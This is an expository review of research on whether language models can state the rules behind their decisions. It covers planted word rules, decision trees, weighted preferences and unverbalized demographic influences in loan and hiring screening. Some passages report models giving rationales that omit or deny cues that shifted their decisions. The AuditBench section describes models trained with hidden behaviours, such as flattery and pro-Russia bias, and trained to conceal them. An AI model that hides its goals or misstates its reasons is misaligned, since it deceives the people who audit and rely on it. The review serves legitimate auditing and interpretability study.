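# Unstated influences in realistic language-model decisions, and what they show about tests with planted rules

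## Using a rule and being able to state it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can sort texts or screen applications and write out reasons for each decision. Those reasons do not always match what influenced the decision. Researchers study this mismatch in two kinds of experiment. In one, they plant a simple rule in a model and ask the model to state it. In the other, they give the model the kinds of decisions that employers, lenders and universities make, change one detail of an application, and check whether the change shifts the outcome without the model mentioning that detail in its written reasons.

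Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, ran an experiment of the first kind. They showed models short strings of words, each labeled true or false according to a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'", and asked for the label of a new string. Because they wrote the rules, they can use a program to check every label a model gives, and they can compare any rule the model states with the one they wrote.

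In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) about 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions that differed in the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only about one in eight of the responses where the decision changed. In the paper's printed example, the model's reasoning focuses on the applicant's debts, which were identical in both versions. The model was given no rule about religion, and nobody can state in one sentence the rule it uses to grant loans.

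### The terms

A model's *decision rule* is the mapping from inputs to decisions that it follows, whether or not anyone can state it. The loan screener and the lizard classifier both have decision rules in this sense. A *planted rule* is one that experimenters put into a model by training or prompting, so they know its content.

The model's account can take two forms. A *self-report* is its answer when someone asks what drives its decisions. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Either may leave out or misdescribe what happened inside the model. *Faithfulness* is how closely a stated explanation matches what drives the decisions.

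A *cue* is a detail of the input, such as a name, a college or a writing style, that may signal a demographic group or a context. Researchers test a cue with a *counterfactual pair*, which is two versions of one input that are meant to differ only in that cue. The pair is *discordant* if the model's decisions on the two versions differ. An *unverbalized influence* is a factor that systematically changes the model's decisions but is not given as a reason in its reasoning. *Bias* here means only the systematic shift that a cue causes. Whether the shift is unfair is a separate question, and the answer may be different for an applicant's religion than for their fluent Spanish.

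Repeating a detail, citing it as a reason and being influenced by it are easy to confuse. A model that summarises an application before deciding will often repeat the applicant's age and occupation, but this does not show how much either affected the decision. A model that cites a detail as a reason presents it as having affected the decision, but a reader cannot tell from the text of one response whether it did.

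The reasons a model states can differ from those that led to its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that a chain of thought may bring up a hint only while checking a finished answer, when the hint played no part in reaching it. It is more troubling when something influences the answer and the model doesn't acknowledge it. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. A person draws a coloured chip from one of two urns and reports its colour, and the model has to judge how reliable the report is. The model treated the report as carrying no information in 77% of sessions when the prompt described the person as a Black elementary-school boy, compared with 17% for a white boy and 13% for a person without any description. The chip and the report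 were the same throughout. A typical justification was that "the participant's race and age are not used in the assessment".

That sentence repeats the cue and denies its influence, while the cue moves the outcome by 60 points. It may even be accurate in a narrow way. The model did not use race to estimate the boy's reliability, because it made no estimate, but the description had a large effect on whether it would make one. Under the definition above this is an unverbalized influence, since the model does not give race as a reason. (The stricter formal definition that Arcuschin and colleagues use would count the denial as a mention.)

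An explanation can also leave out a cue without misdescribing the decision. Zaman and Srivastava argue that any explanation in ordinary language compresses a computation spread over a very large network, so some omissions make it incomplete but not unfaithful. How much an omission matters depends on the size of the omitted factor's effect, though even a small effect can decide a case.

### A small influence near a threshold

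Suppose a screener rates loan applicants from 0 to 10 on four features and adds up the ratings with weights of 4 for credit record, 3 for income, 2 for time in the current job and 1 for savings. The total runs from 0 to 100, and the screener approves anyone with 60 or more. One cue, such as a sentence about the applicant's congregation, adds one point to the total.

| Applicant | Credit (×4) | Income (×3) | Job (×2) | Savings (×1) | Score without cue | Score with cue | Decision |
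|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 70 | 71 | approved both times |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 49 | 50 | rejected both times |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 59 | 60 | approved only with the cue |

The cue raised all three scores by the same amount and changed one decision. If 1,000 applicants' scores were spread evenly over the whole numbers from 40 to 79, there would be 25 applicants at each score. The screener would approve 500 applicants without the cue and 525 with it, because the 25 at 59 would cross the line. The approval rate would rise by 2.5 percentage points, with no visible change for the other 975 applicants.

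For a small cue weight *w* and a threshold *t*, the share of decisions that change is roughly *w* × *f(t)*, where *f(t)* is the share of applicants per point of score near the threshold. Here that is 1 × 0.025, or 2.5%. The gap in approvals therefore depends on the applicants' scores as well as the rule. If all 1,000 applicants had scored 70 or more, the same cue would have changed no decisions. If their scores had been spread evenly between 55 and 64, it would have changed 100.

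An honest explanation of applicant C's approval could leave out the cue. C has 60 points with the cue, and 42 of them come from credit record and income. A screener that cited those two features would be naming the largest contributions. A list of main reasons would leave out a factor worth one point in sixty, even though C would have failed without it. Someone who read only C's file would see an ordinary close call with sensible reasons.

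Real models are noisier than this screener. Arcuschin and colleagues found that 5 to 20% of their pairs were discordant, but the net shifts they reported averaged only 3.4 percentage points. If 100 of 1,000 pairs are discordant and the net shift is 3.4 points, then 67 decisions changed in the direction of the bias and 33 against it. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the researchers drew one response per version with random sampling switched on. A single discordant pair is therefore weak evidence, even if its rationale looks suspicious. Researchers need hundreds of pairs to establish the influence, and even then they cannot be certain which decisions it changed.

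The loan result also comes from a single 2025 model, and newer models may behave differently. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, with cases that differed only in the person's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The threshold arithmetic calls for some caution here, because the cases came from only 12 base profiles per domain. If none of the 12 were near the decision threshold, a name could slightly raise every score without changing any yes-or-no decision. Ratings from 1 to 5 have four thresholds instead of one, and in hiring they were 0.047 points higher for Black-associated names than for white-associated ones, but that difference was too small to remain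 significant after the correction.

### How realistic decisions differ from planted rules

Realistic decisions differ from those in tests with planted rules. They depend on many features with small weights, the features carry social meaning, and there is no agreed true rule.

With the lizard rule, one word determines the label, and one short sentence states the whole rule. Even the toy screener needs four weights, a threshold and a cue for a full statement, and a model that reads a page of free text may respond to much more, including the formality of the prose. If such a model reports that it goes "mostly by credit record and income", that is a fair summary, but whether it counts as a correct statement of the rule depends on how much omission the experimenter allows. The lizard rule doesn't require that choice. In a similarly simple and popular test, researchers plant a hint in a question,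 such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Would this change your answer?* that such tests have one known input feature and one predefined output.

Cues with social meaning cause a different sort of problem. Developers train models to be careful about race, though not about arbitrary subjects such as lizards, and this training affects what the models write as well as what they decide. Arnold and colleagues found that models invoked race when the prompt said "Black" but not when it used the Spanish word *negro*, so the caution was tied to particular words rather than to the group. Socially loaded cues also carry other associations. Vohra and Ravikiran concede that the names in their study suggest social class, which their design cannot separate from race, so a pair may differ in more than the cue under test. Removing the names does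 not solve the problem. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study set in Singapore, found that models could still infer demographic groups from subtler sociocultural markers left in anonymised résumés.

A model may also recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked their models to rank four identical applications under names that signalled different races. When later asked what the request had been for, the models described it in their own words as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They ranked the four applicants equal every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. These ties therefore don't show how the models would treat those names on applications of unequal quality.

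The loan screener does have a decision rule, since a trained network turns inputs into outputs in a definite way, apart from random sampling. But the rule has no short description that an experimenter could use as an answer key. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) shows that even "the effect of race" depends on how race is signalled. The study signalled a user's race by name, dialect, earlier conversation or explicit label in 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, and measured how each cue changed the models' answers compared with no cue. These changes correlated at only about 0.66 across different types of cue for the same group, but at about 0.98 between Black and white users signalled by the same type of cue. In some cases one cue pointed to an advantage for Black users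 and another to a disadvantage. A model that claimed to favour Black users slightly would therefore be right or wrong depending on which cue the experimenter chose.

Researchers can still test a stated rule by checking its predictions. If a model reports that formal writing helps an applicant, they can vary the formality of applications and count approvals. Karvonen and colleagues score predictions about specific edits to a prompt, rather than treating any written explanation of the behaviour as the truth.

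### What planted rules give up

Planted rules are attractive because they allow exact scoring. Experimenters can measure how often a model followed the rule and how often it stated the rule correctly. They can also compare methods of *rule elicitation*, meaning any way of getting a description of a model's decision rule. *Black-box* methods use only inputs and outputs, while *white-box* methods also use the model's internal activations or gradients.

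Even if a model labels every test string correctly, we can't be certain which rule it is following. Sherburn and colleagues note that the rule might be "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where *zyrpluk* is a made-up word that no test string contains. They accept a stated rule if it describes the model's behaviour on a wide enough range of new examples. This standard is reasonable for word strings but far harder to meet for loan applications, where nobody can list all the details that might matter.

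Planting an exact rule also makes a test less realistic, and it can damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules, for instance on whether to buy a car. The training had taught the models to answer with a single "yes" or "no". When Wang and colleagues asked one of them to explain a decision, it produced no rationale. This was a side effect of the training, so it is not evidence about language models in general.

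Tests can also err in the opposite direction, by planting rules that are too easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched the models so that each quirk appeared about equally often, but white-box tools still detected it far more easily in some models than in others. The method closest to ordinary model training often produced the quirks that were hardest to detect. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three kinds of white-box tool that had helped to uncover planted behaviours also helped to predict behaviours that nobody had planted. None did better than reading the transcript alone.

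This is why a result from planted rules needs a test of *transfer*, which checks whether the conclusion holds, or the tool works, in realistic decisions too. The test need not cover all three differences at once. Wang and colleagues trained models to take demographic shortcuts on medical exam questions: a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, and low doses for Asian patients. These shortcuts have social meaning, and the researchers still know which rules they planted. However, each shortcut ties one feature to one kind of answer, so the experiment does not test what happens when a cue is worth one point in sixty.

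## Simple yes-or-no rules planted in a model

### Rules about strings of five words

The lizard rule comes from ArticulateRules, the dataset that Sherburn and colleagues built for their experiments. Each input is a string of five lower-case words or digits. The dataset has 29 types of rule. Some concern a single word ("starts with the word W"), others combine two conditions ("contains the word W and a digit"), and a few depend on the whole string ("words are in alphabetical order"). The researchers finished most of the work by June 2023, so the models they tested are now several generations old.

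A model sees 32 or 64 labelled strings and then has to label a new string, choose between two descriptions of the rule, or write the rule in its own words. The prompt includes a note that a simple English sentence is enough to state the rule. The researchers solved the tasks by hand and could work out every rule from 16 examples, so the models had enough evidence.

Ordinary examples leave some rules ambiguous. If "dog" only appears in lower case, nobody can tell whether "DOG" would count. The dataset therefore includes 15 ways of altering a string, which the researchers call adversarial attacks. An attack may change a word's case, misspell "receive" as "recieve", replace "cat" with the Spanish "gato", split "frog" into "fro g" or insert an instruction. The altered strings specify the rule more precisely for the model and let the researchers check how closely its labels follow the rule on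 unusual inputs.

In the first experiment, Sherburn and colleagues did not train the models and gave them all the evidence about the rule in the prompt. For each model, they picked the three rule types on which its labels were most accurate and tested its explanations on those. Ada, Babbage and Curie are smaller versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

| Model | Correct labels, ordinary strings | Correct labels, altered strings | Correct choice between two rules | Correct rule in own words |
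|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| Curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| Babbage | 92% | 73% | 51% | 0% |
| Ada | 96% | 82% | 51% | 0% |

GPT-3 labelled almost as well as GPT-4 but could rarely state the rule, and it did no better than chance when choosing between two descriptions. GPT-4's lead may come partly from its training to follow instructions, which the GPT-3 models lacked. Its 72% score also comes from three rule types that it handled best, so it probably overstates how well GPT-4 would do on all 29.

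In the second experiment, Sherburn and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the task. Before training, it labelled ordinary strings with more than 90% accuracy on only 5 of the 29 rule types, and neither better prompts nor more examples changed this much. After training on 300 labelled problems, it passed 90% on 20 types. They then kept ten types on which it made no mistakes and trained it on another 500 problems with altered strings. After this, it labelled both ordinary and altered strings with at least 90% accuracy on all ten types.

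They then asked this model to write down the rule, with the labelled examples still in the prompt. It got none of the ten rule types right in 200 attempts. Next they trained it on correct explanations for nine of the types and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each type. Accuracy stayed at zero for seven types and rose above 15% for only one.

Many of the wrong answers were partly right: the model often named the word that mattered but got the rest of the rule wrong. For the rule "ends with 'sharp'", it wrote that the input contains the word "sharp" and a noun. For "contains the word 'broke'", it claimed that "broke" had to be in the fourth position and not capitalised. The scoring gave no credit for partly right answers, which is sensible if the goal is a complete rule. But a partial answer might be enough for someone auditing loan decisions, who would find it useful to learn that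 religion plays any part at all.

The model did somewhat better when it only had to recognise the rule, choosing the correct description more often than chance on six of the ten types. On "does not start with the word W", however, it was right only 8% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so something in the wording must have made it favour the wrong option. Training on similar questions about other rules raised this figure to 73% and brought nine of the ten types above chance.

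The researchers also tested how well the planted rule describes the model's labels on unfamiliar inputs by leaving one kind of alteration out of training and then measuring accuracy on it. The model still scored above 90% on all ten types when they left out inserted instructions, but on only six when they left out inserted spaces and three when they left out changes to text formatting. A model trained this way could state the planted rule perfectly and still misdescribe how it labels an unfamiliar input.

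Sherburn and colleagues conclude that the models of the time struggled to explain even simple behaviour, though GPT-4 showed early signs of the ability. They regard success on their test as necessary but not sufficient for faithful self-explanation. The labelled examples are in the prompt when the model states the rule, so it could label strings by one process and then infer the rule separately from the examples. Its answer would then be a correct inference about the data rather than a report about itself. Failure is easier to interpret, but the researchers are cautious about that too, because they had only ten rule types to train on and acknowledge that a simple change to the training might have worked.

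### Later models on similar tasks

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) compares GPT-4's stated rule with both the correct rule and GPT-4's own labels. GPT-4 saw sets of objects, some of which belonged to a made-up category called "wudsy". It stated the rule it had inferred and labeled new objects, and the researchers checked whether the stated rule would have produced those labels. A model that inferred the wrong rule can pass this check if it states that rule accurately. The Debrief, reporting on what appears to be the same experiment, gives the agreement as 96.3% for rules built from "and", "or" and "not".

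However, GPT-4 stated its rule before labelling the new objects, so it could apply the sentence it had just written, which is easier than describing a rule that has already guided a decision. People are not especially good at describing such rules either; in the earlier human study that supplied the task, participants' descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to be applying.

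Newer models still do worse than people when the rules involve more than one feature. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, in a text adventure. In some tasks, a guardian's class and role determine which weapon defeats it. For example, the class might determine the weapon's size and the role its colour. The models read accounts of earlier fights, which contain enough information to work out the rule, and then try to choose the right weapon for a new guardian in as few attempts as possible. In a separate question, they describe the rule, and a grader scores the description 0, 1 or 2.

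Human players led the strongest models by 30% on stating the rule but by only 13% on playing efficiently. The size of the gap is uncertain because only seven people played and several of the models were smaller versions of their developers' systems. Across all model-task combinations, better descriptions went with better play (rank correlation 0.54, compared with 0.85 for humans). Some models still played fairly well while stating almost nothing correct. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to copying, because reusing a weapon from the accounts often works when only a few different ones appear there. A model that copies has not learned the rule, so its failure to state the rule does not mean that it left out something that guided its choice.

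Training a model to follow a rule can also make it worse at reporting that rule. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes models trained to leave certain ingredients out of recipes. Their compliance rose from 4% to 90%, while their score for reporting the constraints when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Their verbal reports were still more accurate than a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The paper concludes that the models had trouble listing their constraints on request, but had not lost access to them in general. GPT-3's results fit this pattern, since it could sometimes recognise a rule it could not write down.

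Other results are more encouraging. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that training models to explain their classifications improved their explanations on other classification tasks too. Some of these explanations only had to pick out influential words, such as "love" or "bad" in a text whose sentiment the model had judged, which is easier than stating a whole rule. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which fine-tuned models described a learned preference for risk and reported the numerical weights behind their choices. GPT-3's complete failure therefore doesn't reflect a general limit on what fine-tuned models can report.

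### Decision trees with true and false explanations

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, studied how far an auditor should rely on a model's explanation and whether it is worth looking inside the model as well. They trained models to give explanations of known quality, then measured how well an outside observer could predict the models' decisions from different kinds of evidence.

The 720 models are all versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Each makes yes-or-no decisions in one of three settings: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request breaks a safety policy. An input has ten labelled fields, five with two possible values (such as new or used) and five with numbers (such as price). A randomly drawn decision tree of depth 1 to 4 determines the correct answer. At depth 1 the rule depends on one field, for instance "yes if the car does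 32 miles per gallon or less". At depth 4 it depends on four fields, and a complete statement of the rule has to cover 16 combinations of conditions.

The researchers trained the rule into each model's parameters with 100,000 examples and kept only models that were more than 95% accurate on new cases. Experimenters can also plant a bias through instructions in a system prompt, but then a tool that reads the model's internals might simply detect those instructions.

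A third of the models learned to add a truthful reason to their answer, such as "yes, because oversight = Low and risk > 70". Another third learned to give a false reason, taken from a second tree that uses entirely different fields. The rest learned only to answer yes or no. When prompted for a reason, these last models mostly gave none or made one up. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with their car-buying model.

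The test then ran as follows:

1. Zhong and colleagues generated 100 inputs for each model and drew ten at random. The observer saw these ten with the model's answers.
2. In some conditions the observer also received one further kind of evidence about the same ten inputs. This could be the model's explanation or the output of a tool that reads its internals. To get an explanation, the researchers started the model's reply with its own answer and the word "because", and let it write ten more tokens (words or parts of words).
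3. GPT-5.1, acting as the *rule extractor*, read all the evidence and wrote down a decision rule.
4. GPT-4.1, acting as the *rule applier*, used that rule to predict the model's answers on the other 90 inputs.

The extractor and applier were the same in every condition, so differences in accuracy come from the added evidence and how well GPT-5.1 used it.

### What internal access can add

Giving every observer the same ten examples guards against what Zhong and colleagues call the *elicitation confounder*. An auditor who finds a hidden rule with a white-box tool may wrongly credit the tool when the model would have stated the rule if asked. A fair test has to compare what the auditor learns using the tool with what they could have learned by questioning the model.

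The paper also gives a limit on how much a tool can help. Let *I* be the information that the tool's output adds about the model's next answer for someone who already has the ten examples, the explanation and the new input. The best predictor with the tool can then beat the best predictor without it by at most √(*I*/2). If the output only repeats information already in the examples and explanation, both *I* and the gain are zero.

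The proof uses the fact that an ideal predictor's accuracy depends on how far its probabilities are from 50%. If it gives "yes" a probability of 80%, for example, it will answer yes and be right 80% of the time. New evidence can improve its accuracy only by changing those probabilities, and the information in the evidence limits the average size of the changes.

The limit is loose when *I* is above zero. A gain of five percentage points requires *I* to be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats (a unit of information), while an evenly balanced yes-or-no question contains 0.69 nats. Under this formula, a tool that supplied less than 1% of the missing information could account for the five points. The limit also applies to perfect predictors, and GPT-5.1, which is not one, might benefit from a tool that only draws its attention to a pattern in the ten examples.

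The table below shows the share of the remaining 90 answers that the observer predicted correctly, averaged over all depths and settings. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two percentage points either way.

| Evidence | Model gives no explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
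| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Examples and simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Examples and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Voting among decision trees (no language model) | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Truthful explanations raised accuracy by almost nine points and did at least as well as any method that examined the model's internals. False explanations lowered it by about two. They misled the extractor somewhat, since it included fields from the false rule 21.8% of the time, compared with the 15.2% expected by chance. The harm may have stayed small because GPT-5.1 could check each stated reason against ten actual decisions, which an applicant with a single rejection letter cannot do.

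When explanations were missing or false, only the two gradient-based methods helped, by about three to five points. A gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" changes when part of the input changes slightly, and relevance patching refines this idea. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led by about ten points.

The last row of the table shows the result for a program that uses no internal information. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples and takes a vote among the rest. For models with false explanations, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. The program is built on the assumption that the rule is a decision tree, which an auditor of a real hiring system would not know. Still, its result suggests that better use of the same ten examples could have achieved some of the tool's apparent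 gain.

The truthful explanations provide little evidence about introspection, because Zhong and colleagues trained the models to produce them. The 81.8% measures how useful a correct explanation is to an observer. ArticulateRules addresses whether a model would give a correct explanation without such training.

### How accuracy falls as rules grow

Results decline steeply with depth, which the averages don't show. The table gives the results for models without explanations. Its right-hand columns show how well the extracted rule named the correct fields, measured by F1 score, which penalises both missing fields and wrongly included ones.

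| Fields in the rule | Accuracy, examples only | Accuracy with relevance patching | Field score, examples only | Field score with relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

At depth 4, every method that used a language model scored between 57% and 61%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A crude program that copies the answer from the most similar of the ten examples scored 59%.

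Part of the problem is that ten examples do not cover the rule. If each of the 16 combinations is equally likely, ten random inputs reach 16 × (1 − (15/16)¹⁰), or about 7.6, on average. An observer who knew all the fields and thresholds could predict the answers for those combinations and would have to guess the rest, for an accuracy of about 74%. The methods did much worse, so they must also have failed to recover the fields and thresholds.

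Explanations of single decisions have the same problem. "Yes, because logging = Off" may be entirely true of one case without showing what the model does when logging is on. The researchers also cut each explanation off after ten tokens, which leaves little room to state four conditions.

Relevance patching helped much more with naming fields than with predicting answers. Averaged over depths, it raised the field score by 16.8 points and accuracy by 4.7. An observer can know that price matters without knowing at which price the answer changes, or for which cars. With four fields in the rule, 81% of the fields the observer named were correct, but it named only 46% of those that mattered.

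An incomplete rule can still predict most of a model's answers. In one of the paper's examples, a car-buying model decided by colour, horsepower and drivetrain. Using an improved version of the method, the extractor produced the rule that the model answers yes for white cars with front-wheel drive. This rule predicted 75% of the model's answers even though it omitted horsepower. That figure alone would not show that one of the three relevant fields was missing.

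### Why gradients helped and sparse autoencoders did not

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers give each feature a short description, such as "car brands and models". An active feature indicates that the model represents something, but the feature may have no bearing on the decision. For example, a feature for car brands will respond to the word "BMW" whether or not the rule uses the brand.

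Zhong and colleagues tested this explanation on 80 car-buying models. They used each tool to score the importance of each of the five two-valued fields, then measured how much of the variation in the scores depended on the field's identity, its value, and whether it belonged to the planted rule. With relevance patching, belonging to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation, and the field's identity and value together accounted for about 5%. With one way of ranking autoencoder features, identity alone accounted for 33% and belonging to the rule for 0.2%. The version of the autoencoder tool in the table above had a different weakness. The descriptions of the features it selected hardly ever mentioned the fields.

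A second check, on all ten fields, compared a tool's scores for the same field when it was in the rule and when it was not. A useful tool should usually score the field higher when it is in the rule. Both gradient methods did so more than 79% of the time for every field. The autoencoder tools did so about 50% of the time, which is chance.

These results apply to a setting where most fields have no effect. Pando contains no rule like the earlier loan screener's, where every feature adds something to the total. A tool that separates relevant from irrelevant fields might still miss a very small cue.

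The researchers also had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spend about 25 hours looking for a better method than relevance patching. It tried 78 variants and discarded more than half, including several based on autoencoder features. The best one improved accuracy by only one to two points.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are the only white-box tools in their comparison that reliably improve predictions, and that white-box tools should have to beat direct questioning. They acknowledge that their rules are artificial, the fields are clearly labelled and the model is small. An auditor could also choose which inputs to test, while their observer was given ten random ones. Because accuracy depends on both the evidence and how well GPT-5.1 uses it, they also report the field scores and analyse the tools' outputs directly.

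They argue that the negative results still matter, because tools that fail in a favourable setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one. That is plausible, but realistic decisions may not be harder in every respect. The autoencoders were built for the original Gemma model, before anyone planted a rule in it. A model learns about gender and religion throughout its original training, so an autoencoder might represent those more clearly than a recently planted rule about cars. The researchers did try to keep the model closer to its original state by mixing general text into the training that planted the rule, but this made no significant difference. Even a clear feature for religion would not solve the main problem, because it would be active whenever an application mentioned religion, whether or not that affected the decision.

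### Planted behaviours that are not rules over fields

Researchers can also plant behaviours that involve no list of fields or thresholds. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger open model from Meta, with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They also trained the models not to admit to them. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

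With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many different openings for the target to continue, and needed no access to the target's internals. White-box tools improved results on some models and worsened them on others. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a *tool-to-agent gap*, in which a tool produces relevant evidence but the agent ignores or misreads it. For instance, a summary might describe a model's steadily rising enthusiasm, but the agent would report flattery.

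The special treatment of Anthropic researchers resembles the affiliation cues in hiring because it depends on who the user seems to be. Ordinary questioning rarely uncovered it, and no white-box tool helped. Making the model write the user's side of a conversation worked, because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic and the agent followed up on the hint. This method succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model with the weaker training against confession, and in 14 of 16 on another.

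That success depended on traces of the training examples, and an unplanted influence might not leave such readable traces. Sheshadri and colleagues raise a similar concern about their whole benchmark, because narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. Zhong and colleagues add that AuditBench neither limits the number of questions nor controls what the models reveal about themselves, which makes it hard to tell how much a white-box tool adds to questioning alone.

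## Learned preferences with known weights

The toy loan screener uses weights, unlike the word rules and the decision trees. Anyone who trades a better credit record against a lower income in effect uses them too. *Self-interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025) planted weighted rules, which makes it the closest of the planted cases to a real decision. It trained two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to trade off five features in every choice, then asked them how much each feature counted.

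### Training on choices alone

The experiment ran as follows:

1. The researchers set up 100 kinds of choice, each with a character who makes it. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. Five numbers describe each option, such as a vacuum's suction power, noise level and hose reach.
2. For each character they drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. A negative weight means that the character prefers less of something.
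3. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 choices that followed these weights. The training examples showed two options and the answer "A" or "B", but never the weights.
4. They gave the models new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind the answers.
5. In a fresh conversation, with no earlier choices in view, they asked each model how heavily it had weighted each feature, on a scale from −100 to 100.

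Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, reuse this design and write out the rule. An option *x* has a utility of

*U*(*x*) = Σ *p*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the weight of feature *i*, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of that feature's range. The fraction puts every feature on a scale from 0 to 1, so that miles and decibels can go into the same sum. The character chooses the option with the higher total.

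One of their prompts has Prometheus choosing between two hotels. The table uses those hotels, with ranges and weights made up for illustration.

| Feature | Range | Weight | Hotel A | Hotel B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre (miles) | 0–10 | 40 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 11.2 | 19.6 |
| Room size (square feet) | 200–600 | 60 | 458 | 428 | 38.7 | 34.2 |
| Guest rating (stars) | 1–5 | −40 | 4.0 | 3.1 | −30.0 | −21.0 |
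| Noise (decibels) | 30–70 | 100 | 37 | 46 | 17.5 | 40.0 |
| Age of building (years) | 0–50 | −50 | 0 | 2 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Total | | | | | 37.4 | 70.8 |

This Prometheus chooses hotel B, which is farther out, smaller, noisier, older and worse reviewed. Most travellers would choose hotel A. Random weights often produce such odd tastes, which is why the researchers use them. A model that guessed the weights from general knowledge of hotels would get distance, rating and noise backwards.

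A single choice gives little information about the weights. But over many choices, a model with these preferences will keep picking the noisier hotel even when that hotel is worse on other features. The regression finds the five weights that best predict the full set of choices.

The experiment yields three sets of weights: those planted in the model, those estimated from its choices, and those it reports. Atkinson and colleagues call the correlation between the planted and estimated weights *decision performance*. They measure faithfulness as the correlation between the estimated and reported weights, so a model that learned the planted preferences imperfectly can still score well by reporting the imperfect version. ArticulateRules, by contrast, gave credit only for the planted rule.

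A score of this kind doesn't strictly need a planted rule, because regression can estimate weights for any model that makes enough decisions. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) does this for Gemini 2.0's ratings of job candidates, and points out that the method summarises average effects without assuming that the model itself adds up weights. (Later work applies regression to real demographic cues as well.)

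### How accurate the reports were

| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and the tuned model's choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| The tuned model's choices and its own reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The tuned model's choices and an untuned model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Choices and reports after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models learned the preferences well and reported them with moderate accuracy. If both sets of weights followed a normal distribution around zero, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that the models reported the right direction for about 68% of features, compared with 50% for guessing. At a correlation of 0.75, the figure would be 77%. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

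The third row shows that untuned copies of the same models, given the same questions, could not guess the random weights that the tuned models had learned. The tuned models also could not have worked out the weights by looking back at their choices, because the choices and reports came from separate conversations.

For the last row, the researchers gave the tuned models examples of correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They call this introspection training, but say they don't know whether the models introspect.

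Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are generally sceptical of claims that language models can observe their own workings, but they describe this as the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature. They add that anyone who can sample the model's choices can estimate the weights, as the researchers did. An auditor with that access would learn more from running the regression than from a report that correlates at 0.5. The report becomes valuable when decisions are too few or too varied for a regression, but its accuracy is also hardest to check in those cases.

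### Preferences nobody planted

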